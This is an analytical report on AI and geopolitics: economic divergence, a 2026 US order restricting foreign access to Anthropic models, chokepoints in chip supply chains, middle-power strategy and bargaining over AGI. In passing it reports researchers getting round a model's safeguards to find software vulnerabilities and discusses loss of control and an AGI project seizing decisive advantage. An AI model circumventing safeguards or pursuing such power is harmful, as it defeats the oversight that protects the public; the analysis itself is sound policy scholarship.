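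International organisations worry more about a gap between rich and poor countries than about one country leaving all the others behind. The IMF's *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) models a world economy in which countries differ in how much of their work AI could affect, how well prepared they are to use it, and whether they have access to it. It finds that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it. *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), from the UN Development Programme, warns that AI could reverse poorer countries' long progress in catching up.

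The White House Council of Economic Advisers made a similar comparison with the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). None of these studies shows that the country with the best models would grow faster than other rich countries that can buy access to those models.

### From a technical lead to dominance

The data offer the strongest evidence that a technical lead exists, and some evidence that it persists. American companies have stayed ahead for more than three years despite open-weight models, smuggling and distillation, but Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of them. Such a lead could last a long time without turning into dominance.

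No country has yet pulled ahead in growth in a way that anyone could attribute to better models. This is only weak evidence against Davidson, because today's AI can't replace most workers. A better test would compare productivity growth in countries that use the best models with growth in similar countries that use slightly older ones. The effect would be very hard to detect, because the lag is only a few months and the gains are so small.

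The evidence on dependence is mixed. In the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, according to China Daily, so many developers have an alternative to American models. OpenRouter isn't representative of large companies, many of which buy directly from AI developers. Kahl and Mitre add that American investment goes mostly to wealthy partner countries, while China offers cheaper, "good enough" systems to developing ones. A country that lost access to American models today could probably fall back on Chinese models, which are about six months behind. It would have more trouble replacing American compute, because the United States has most of the world's supply and China can't yet make enough chips for itself.

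The American restrictions on frontier models in June 2026 offer some evidence of whether a leader would use others' dependence on it to set terms, which can't be judged from test scores and output figures.

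## How economic weight becomes the power to set rules

In June 2026, the American government barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but it is the clearest case so far of a government using its control over a frontier model.

### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic, which built the models, set the first limits itself. It thought one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at exploiting security flaws in software to release to everyone. On 7 April, it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find such flaws in their own software (Anthropic, 2026). The partners it named, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, were American. On 2 June, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

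The same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs officials to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and officials would help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing.

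Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two newer models it had just released. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes.

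Accounts of the order's scope differ. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes a cut-off of all foreign access, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the global withdrawal of a technology. Anthropic's announcements explain the difference. The order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

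The government's stated reason was security. Lutnick warned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreign attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

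On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign staff but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners that the government had individually approved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) describe a request. If it was a request, it was probably hard to refuse two weeks after the order to Anthropic.

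The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government later lifted the limits on GPT-5.6.

### What the June order did and didn't test

The order shows that a government can cut off access to a frontier model within hours and without consulting anyone abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026). The order was a private letter of the kind the Commerce Department regularly sends to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

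The government had never used such an order on AI models or access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Export law governs transfers of technology, but a foreign user of Fable 5 receives only answers, and the model stays on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that it is unsettled whether answering a prompt counts as an export. If a court decided that it doesn't, the government would need another legal basis for such an order.

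The episode is much weaker evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. No foreign bank or hospital could have come to rely on it, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. Losing every American model after ten years of building a health service around them would be very different.

Washington also didn't ask foreign governments for anything in return for access, such as changing a tax, dropping a Chinese supplier or voting a certain way. To set a rule, a state has to tell others what they must do to keep their access, and they have to believe they will keep it if they comply.

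### Control of a hub

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states turn economic connections into power. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect to whatever everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

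Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, against the European Union's wishes. EU law forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions, but most large companies left Iran anyway because they couldn't risk losing American customers and dollar payments.

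Frontier models allow both the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. Lutnick's order used the first. The second is possible because Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A foreign ministry that used the model would therefore have a month of its questions stored with a company subject to American law. Nothing suggests that the US government has used this data to spy on foreign customers, but the data would be an obvious source of intelligence.

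A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own, because a payment network is useless unless other banks are on it. An AI model, by contrast, works just as well for a company even if every other company uses a different one. The leader's models would therefore remain a hub only while they were clearly better, or while nobody else had enough chips to serve the customers.

The quality of the alternative matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader's model raises a country's output by 2% and the best rival model raises it by 1.8%. Apart from the cost of switching, losing the leader's model would reduce output by about 0.2%, so the country should reject any condition that costs more than that. Now suppose the leader has AGI that multiplies output by five, while the best alternative only doubles it. Losing access would cost the country 60% of its output, so it might accept almost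 any condition that costs less. Even if it saw only a 50% chance that the leader would cut off access, it should still accept conditions costing up to 30% of its output.

### Conditions, standards and ownership

The United States already attaches conditions to access to its technology. In 2020, it extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, then stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after negotiations that involved the American government. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems in exchange for access to American technology.

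Technical standards can spread a leader's rules without any threat. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easy it is to find. Anthropic hopes this work could become the start of a template for global coordination. If the American government used such a scale to decide which models companies may release, the scale would affect what people everywhere could use, even though other governments might have had no part in writing it. Those governments might still prefer it to having no standard.

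A leader could also use its income to buy foreign companies, land and data centres. Ownership brings profits and some say over how a business is run, but this control is limited because the host government can change the law or seize the property. The British government bought 44% of the Suez Canal company's shares in 1875. Egypt nationalised the company in 1956, and Britain invaded with France and Israel to get the canal back. American control over credit then proved more effective than Britain's shares and troops. The United States refused to support an IMF loan that Britain badly needed until it agreed to withdraw, and Britain agreed within a few weeks.

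A data centre running the leader's AI would be harder to take over than a canal. The host government could seize the building and the chips, but the owner could delete the model remotely or stop updating it. The host would still have valuable computers and could run an open-weight model on them.

### Rival offers of AI systems

The United States and China both want other countries to build on their technology. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of American companies propose packages that include chips, data storage, models, security and applications for sectors such as healthcare or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One declared aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, though those countries would often come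 to depend on the United States instead.

China's offer relies more on open-weight models and low prices, and it also promises a larger role in governance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, and said that AI should not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has less hardware to offer because it is short of chips.

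The American package is probably better for most buyers who can afford it, but the June order showed them that Washington could switch off the best part of it with a letter. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. But the customer would still need newer versions to keep up, and might be running the model on American chips.

Cutting off customers therefore also harms the leader. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from its "global partners" and others, and should not become the long-term default. CNAS recommends that the United States offer other countries AGI without unnecessary constraints on their sovereign choices. A government that followed this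 advice would win more customers but have less control over them.

If AI progress were fast and rivals couldn't copy it, this drawback would matter less, because customers would have nowhere else to go. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect that Washington would then sharply restrict public access to the strongest models, and that allies would lobby for a privileged tier of access. They think another country's access would depend partly on what it could offer or withhold.

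### Two views of what AGI would add

CNAS argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically become dominant by building AGI. It identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power between them:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
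- downstream political effects.

CNAS stresses that all five would work in complicated ways and have limits. Some limits are fairly clear. Bottlenecks and copying could keep the growth gap small, and nuclear weapons could protect a country from military coercion. If billions of people took advice from the leader's models, its government could influence their beliefs, but other governments can block foreign services, as China already does with many American websites.

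Misalignment could reduce the leading state's power, since the first state to deploy AGI would also be the first to risk losing control of it. The political effects of AGI could also strengthen or weaken that state's position. Mass unemployment might leave its government too busy at home to write rules for others, and fear of its power might unite countries that otherwise disagree.

CNAS also divides the future into four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing AGI; in the second, one is close to it; in the third, one has it; and in the fourth, both have it. Most of the danger of a one-state order lies in the third phase, so its length matters a great deal. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Doing so could shorten the third phase, and China could do the same if the United States got AGI first.

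The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar think the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. Their argument, which they present as work in progress, has three steps (MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*):

1. If developers can make AGI do what they intend, the first project has to decide whose instructions it follows. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say, and would control the later systems that the AGI helps to build.
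2. A large enough intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
3. Unless others acted quickly, the project would then have a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

At that point, the project would decide what happened to everyone else. It could share its power, for example by publishing the model, but other countries couldn't make it do so. How likely this outcome is depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody yet knows any of these things, and that current evidence can't rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three.

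The two views are compatible, because MacAskill and Hadshar make a conditional claim and CNAS denies only that dominance would be automatic. They differ on how much work would remain after AGI is invented. In CNAS's view, the leader would still have to find uses for AGI that are worth the money, while MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a system able to do much of that work itself. The third step of their argument is the weakest, because they list things a superintelligence might do without explaining how it would do them. Disarming a nuclear power, for instance, would presumably take equipment that someone has to build and test, and other countries might notice.

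MacAskill and Hadshar accept that other states could stop a government-led project by threatening war, or by threatening to withhold parts needed for chipmaking, until they got a copy of the model. The second threat might work too slowly, because a ban on selling chipmaking machines reduces the supply of future chips but doesn't stop the project from using the chips it already has. If the intelligence explosion took six months on those chips, it could be over before the ban did much damage, but if it required new factories, the suppliers would have time to bargain. A project run by several countries would be harder to stop because it could include the whole chip supply chain.

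### The government or the companies

MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is less likely than a state to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take it over. The June order supports part of this. Anthropic thought the government had made a mistake but complied the same evening, even though its foreign employees lost access to its best models.

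The order gives less reason for confidence about monitoring, because officials acted three days after Fable 5's release, on a finding by researchers at another company. An intelligence explosion might happen inside a developer's own data centres, using unreleased models. The framework in Trump's executive order lets developers show the government models still in development, but participation is voluntary. Segal notes that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, and warns that a sudden breakthrough could find governments unprepared.

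The government could forbid access, but it also relied on Anthropic to resolve the dispute. The company built a new filter before the government lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Afterwards, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and a significant amount of computing power for testing. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

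For now, a foreign customer needs the consent of both the developer and the US government. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, and Lutnick decided which of them could have it back first. The company and the government could also use their power for different purposes. Segal warns that weaker states could lose access to data, compute or models in disputes over taxation or content moderation, and a technology company may care more about the outcome of those disputes than its government does.

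Who inside the company or government gave AGI its instructions would matter a great deal. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that a company might build AGI to obey its chief executive, who could then outwit the board or ignore it. They would prefer a government-led project, partly because democracies have experience controlling political power. A commenter on their post, damc4, replies that no democracy has faced the prospect of a few officials gaining so much power so quickly. If either fear came true, most citizens of the first AGI state might have little more say over the new rules than foreigners would.

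## What other states can do to keep bargaining power

A middle power, such as Germany, Japan or South Korea, is a state with a substantial economy but no frontier AI developer. It could control something the leader needs, build its own models, adopt foreign ones quickly, or bargain jointly with other countries. Which of these makes sense depends on how AI develops.

### Four possible worlds

In their October 2026 advice to middle powers, Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment use two variables. One is how fast frontier AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together they give four worlds:

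| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

A single state could most easily set the economic order in Chokepoint World, a scenario in which one company or a small group builds AI that others can't easily copy, because building it takes enormous amounts of compute and the developers have learned to block distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its gap with China grows rapidly. American developers and their government gain the most. Other countries do well only if they supply something the United States needs and can trade it for access.

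If progress is slower and the premium is large, the leader can still favour some customers over others. Trusted allies gain, but everyone has more time to negotiate. If progress is fast and the premium is small, the leader has little to withhold, and countries that can quickly reorganise their companies and public services gain the most. If progress is slow and the premium is small, AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies. A country can then buy a model that is good enough and compete on how well it uses it, as Ding's theory would predict.

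Winter-Levy and his colleagues accept that the variables in these scenarios are connected and that the world could move from one scenario to another. For example, the premium would stay small in a fast world only if followers also copied faster.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a state can lock away AI whose value is mainly military. If the AI's value is mainly economic, the state has to spread it through its own economy, and ideally its allies' economies, to benefit.

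Winter-Levy and his colleagues think supply-chain leverage would be useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. A supplier can exchange chips or machines for access if the premium is large, and can still sell them at a profit if it is small, since every model needs hardware. This is plausible, but no government seems to have won access to a frontier model by threatening to withhold supplies.

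### What a chokepoint is worth

The concentration of the chip industry is easier to measure than the power that comes with it. *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on chokepoints, measures concentration with an index that adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with only one firm scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

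| Step in the supply chain | Index |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |

Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies dominate the three most concentrated steps. Japanese companies are also major suppliers of silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals used to print chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). China has its own chokepoints, including almost all the world's gallium production.

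Suppliers can do much more damage by stopping sales than by raising prices, because each input is a small part of the final cost. How soon a cut-off hurts depends on which input is cut off. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and would double it every year without a ban. The table compares a ban on new chipmaking machines with a ban on new chips. It assumes that existing factories can keep making 100 units a year and that chips neither improve nor wear out.

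| Years after the cut-off | No cut-off | No new machines | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

A ban on selling new chipmaking machines would have no effect in the first year, although ASML would lose sales immediately. A Dutch ban on sales to the United States alone would do even less, because Taiwanese factories make most of the AI chips that American companies use. The Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan too, which would hurt Taiwan first and then everyone who buys chips. Refusing to service machines already in use would take effect sooner.

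Taiwan could do the most damage in the shortest time, but it relies on American military support against China, so threatening the United States would be a huge risk. South Korea's position is strong, but it doesn't control the whole supply of high-bandwidth memory, because one of the three makers, Micron, is American.

Replacing ASML would take years. The company shipped its first prototypes of the most advanced type of machine in 2006, and chipmakers began using them in mass production only around 2019. The United States would have a head start over a country starting from scratch, partly because ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego. The United States could also use that factory as leverage by cutting off the supply of light sources.

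AGI could shorten the time the leader needs to replace supplies that other states withhold. Suppose building a replacement takes 12 years, half for design and half for making and testing parts. AI that made design ten times as fast would reduce the total to 6.6 years. If robots also sped up the physical work, the leader might need much less time. Fast progress, which makes a chokepoint most valuable, may therefore also end it soonest. In Sytsma's simulations, denying supplies to the leader usually failed against an intelligence explosion.

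So far, Washington has directed its allies' chokepoints more effectively than the allies have used them against it. ASML already faces limits on selling advanced machines to China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would make the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls or face unilateral American restrictions on their equipment. The act would also cover selling and servicing older types of machine.

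The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The trade minister told parliament in November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passed, the government would consider countermeasures with the EU. Resisting American pressure in this way is much easier than making demands, but some people want Europe to do both. Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, proposes withholding ASML's machines from the United States if it denies Europe advanced American models, and talking to China if that fails.

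### Leicht's case against self-sufficiency

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a middle power trying to do without American AI will drift into lasting irrelevance. If a government requires public bodies and some industries to buy a clearly worse domestic model, he says, companies that depend on it will fall behind foreign competitors and need protection themselves. The protection then spreads through the economy. Living standards might still rise, so voters might not object. But the country's share of the world economy would shrink, and a leader with better AI would have little use for the country's inferior model.

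South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed successfully abroad. Leicht doubts that today's middle powers could do the same. South Korea and Taiwan were growing faster than the rest of the world, whereas a country that shut out frontier AI would probably grow more slowly, so rejoining the world market would become more painful every year.

This argument holds only if the frontier premium is large, because a country loses little by using a domestic model that is almost as good. Leicht expects the premium to last because followers are falling behind in money and chips. He adds that AI systems compete directly in areas such as cyber defence and financial trading, so no fixed level of capability is good enough. These are reasonable grounds for a forecast, but Chinese developers have so far stayed within about a year of American ones.

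Leicht advises other states to adopt American AI quickly and specialise in things that will stay scarce, such as chipmaking equipment, factories and drug production. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting their governments and economies to frontier AI. Forethought suggests that access to AI might be enough to keep these countries economically relevant, because most of the factories and skilled workers that AI needs are outside the United States.

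A country that adopts foreign AI widely becomes a more valuable customer, but it also has more to lose if its access is cut off. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests that a country reduce this risk by offering about a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years. In return, any model on sale to American businesses would also be on sale there. He prefers contracts with companies to deals with Washington, because the companies would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions. Deals with Washington can also become tied to unrelated issues, as when American negotiators later brought food safety standards into talks over Britain's technology deal with the United States.

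The June restrictions make such contracts look less secure, because a contract with a foreign government would not have let Anthropic ignore them. Leicht argued at the time that the restrictions did not violate equal access, since Americans had lost Fable 5 too, but Americans lost it only as a side effect of an order aimed at foreigners.

Leicht hopes that American AI companies and European manufacturers will need each other enough to share the gains. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, disagrees in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that whoever controls the combined system will take most of the value, and that Europe would become dependent in its factories as well as its cloud computing. She wants Europe to build its own system. Neither has much evidence on how such partnerships would divide the profits from far more capable AI.

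### National models

A national model can improve a country's bargaining position without matching the frontier. In the earlier example, AGI multiplied a country's output by five and the best alternative doubled it, so losing access would cut output by 60%. If the country had a model that tripled output, the loss would be 40%, and the leader could demand less. The country could use its model as a fallback even if nobody else wanted to buy it, which is the best reply to Leicht's point that the leader has no interest in second-best AI.

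However, the fallback has to be worth its cost and may not be fully independent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites government figures showing that South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Japan's Noetra project, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robotics and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict its access to them. A Chinese open-weight model might provide a similar fallback for much less money.

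Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. This does not require doing everything at home. Chatham House advises governments to choose where to specialise, where to depend on others and when to cooperate. Aligning with a superpower can be faster and cheaper, but it leaves a country exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

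### A shared frontier model

Leicht criticizes self-sufficiency, but he thinks that if the frontier turns out to matter as much as he fears, only a frontier model of their own would fully protect middle powers. A model four months behind would not help if a four-month lead were enough to make the leader dominant.

He estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need around three million advanced Nvidia chips, more than 100 times as many as Noetra plans to use. Ideally, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would all take part. They would commit the money on the first day, with no right to withdraw it, and give it to an organisation run like a private AI company.

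These countries could afford the project, which would cost $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of their combined output. But Brookings reports that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, so the project would have to compete on a much smaller budget. Leicht's figure is an educated guess, and he expects it to rise by at least $100 billion if the countries take six months to approve the money.

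Washington could block the project by restricting chips and the AI coding tools its engineers would need, or retaliate with tariffs and cuts in intelligence sharing. The members could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory in response. Leicht thinks American officials might ignore the project at first because they would expect it to fail. He doubts the project will happen, since finance ministries would have to borrow huge sums without a clear business case, and some of the best candidates for membership still trust their own relationships with Washington.

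Brookings proposes less ambitious cooperation called "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and data centres, but each would control how it uses AI at home. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other services where buyers care who operates the system and under which country's laws. Europe, Japan and South Korea would start with industrial AI, building on Noetra's work.

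Even this would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing programmes can provide only tens of billions. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion in public money. The first should open around mid-2028. Brookings thinks public purchasing could help, because EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on it. Committing 1% of that to shared AI products would create €20 billion in annual demand, though trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers.

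Airbus succeeded with its own capital, clear responsibility for building aircraft and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, failed after spending years on standards with little money and no product that any one organisation had to deliver. Neither precedent involved a rival whose product might improve as quickly as frontier AI.

### Bargaining as a group

Countries could form a coalition without building a model. *The Future's Not Set* proposes that they pool their supply-chain leverage and negotiate together for access to frontier AI. If this failed, they would have lost far less than $500 billion and would have learned whether they could work together on something larger.

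A coalition would make it harder for Washington to punish one supplier and buy from another. It could also combine a threat that works quickly, such as withholding memory chips, with a slower one that is harder to get around, such as withholding ASML's machines. But each member would be tempted to leave in exchange for better access for itself. The countries with the most leverage would probably get the best offers, and losing them would weaken the coalition most.

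Brookings supports collective action but warns against using supplies to apply pressure, because this would invite a confrontation. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. The two approaches may differ little in practice, since mutual dependence restrains Washington only if officials there think the supplies could stop. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more sceptical in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He considers smaller nations already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

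The most drastic threat other states can make is to change sides. Forethought argues that middle powers should help the United States compete with China, but be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if Washington denies them adequate access. This threat could be powerful in a close race, but allies would have to risk their security guarantees and trust that China would treat them better once it no longer needed them.

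### Threats of sabotage

A state that expects a rival to become dominant may consider force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers can deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in this position, and want governments to make the threats clearer and more predictable.

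The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a rival has to stop an AI project before it succeeds, when nobody may know how close it is. A rival that waits too long may lose the ability to act, so it has a reason to strike early.

Suppose a government values the current balance of power at 100, being dominated at 0 and the result of a sabotage campaign at 60. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40%. A mistaken intelligence report that raised its estimate from 30% to 45% could start a conflict, even if the state leading in AGI had changed nothing. That state might respond by hiding its research or spreading it across more sites, which would make the next estimate less reliable.

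No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it from pulling ahead, so the case for deterrence through threats of sabotage rests on scenarios and analogies. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme. Sabotage may delay a project without ending it, and may make the project harder to monitor.

Most middle powers couldn't make such threats credibly, and few would want to threaten an ally. Forethought nevertheless suggests that, late in the race, they might demand a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke a promise to share AI. It also suggests demanding that any American superintelligence refuse to help attack other countries. This refusal would be binding only if the United States couldn't retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power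 to AI. Forethought acknowledges that this might seem insane to Americans. It also expects middle powers to have less leverage the longer they wait to make the demand.

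## Agreements made before anyone has won

The weaker side in a race for AGI is in its strongest bargaining position while the outcome is still uncertain. The stronger side could also gain from a deal then, because it might still lose. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could promise each other now that whichever gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

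### A certain fifth or one chance in five

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. This holds if the first fifth matters more than the last, as it would for a government that mainly wants to keep its people safe and well off. In a simple model, such a government values a share of resources at its square root. The guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.20. The state should prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.20.

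The favourite gains as well. An 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80 to it, but a guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89. It should accept any guaranteed share above 64%. Together, the two states need only 68% to be as well off as in a race, which leaves 32% to bargain over. The next table repeats the calculation for other odds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least the follower should accept | Left to bargain over |
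|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The gains from a deal shrink as the outcome becomes clearer, and vanish once one side has won. They also depend on the two governments roughly agreeing about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will want a share of at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both.

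A risk-neutral state values 20% of resources exactly a fifth as much as all of them, so it is indifferent between a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything. It would still want a deal if racing caused losses. For example, if a race had a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that destroyed everything, and a deal removed that danger, the gamble would be worth 0.18 and the guarantee 0.20.

Most people are more cautious than the square root implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a risk-aversion index of 1.4, whereas the square root has an index of 0.5. Suppose the winner of a race got 99% and the loser 1%. At an index of 1.4, a state with a 20% chance of winning should accept a guaranteed 1.6% rather than race.

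But these guidelines describe people deciding about their own incomes, and a government may care more about its rank. A ruler who wanted world domination might see little difference between 20% and nothing, and would prefer to gamble. A cautious government might also doubt that its 20% share would last. If larger economies grow faster, as Davidson argues, the state with 80% would keep increasing its share unless the deal also covered future output.

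### Why the winner would break its promise

Both states prefer the deal before the race, but afterwards the winner would rather not honour it. If the favourite wins, keeping the agreed 80% is worth 0.89 to it, while taking everything is worth 1. If the underdog wins, it has even more reason to break the deal, which gives it only a fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, so they say the agreement has to be binding.

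A follower that gives up nothing in return for the leader's promise loses nothing if the leader breaks it. But suppose the follower has to stop its own AGI programme, which had a 20% chance of success. Counting success as worth 1, it trades a gamble worth 0.20 for a promise worth 0.45 if kept and nothing if broken. It should agree only if it thinks the leader is at least about 44% likely to keep its word.

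Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is destructive, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it partly because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this point and shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

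An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Two states, a leader and a follower, divide 100 units of output a year for ten years. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of taking everything, but the war would destroy 20 units a year. Fighting is therefore worth 40 units a year to the follower, or 400 over the ten years. Next year the leader will have AGI, and the follower's chance of winning a war will drop to 5%. From then on, the leader has to give it only 4 units a year to make fighting unattractive. Even if the leader gave the follower all 100 units this year, the follower would get only 36 more over the next nine years, for a total of 136. It does better by attacking now, although an equal split for ten years would give each side 500.

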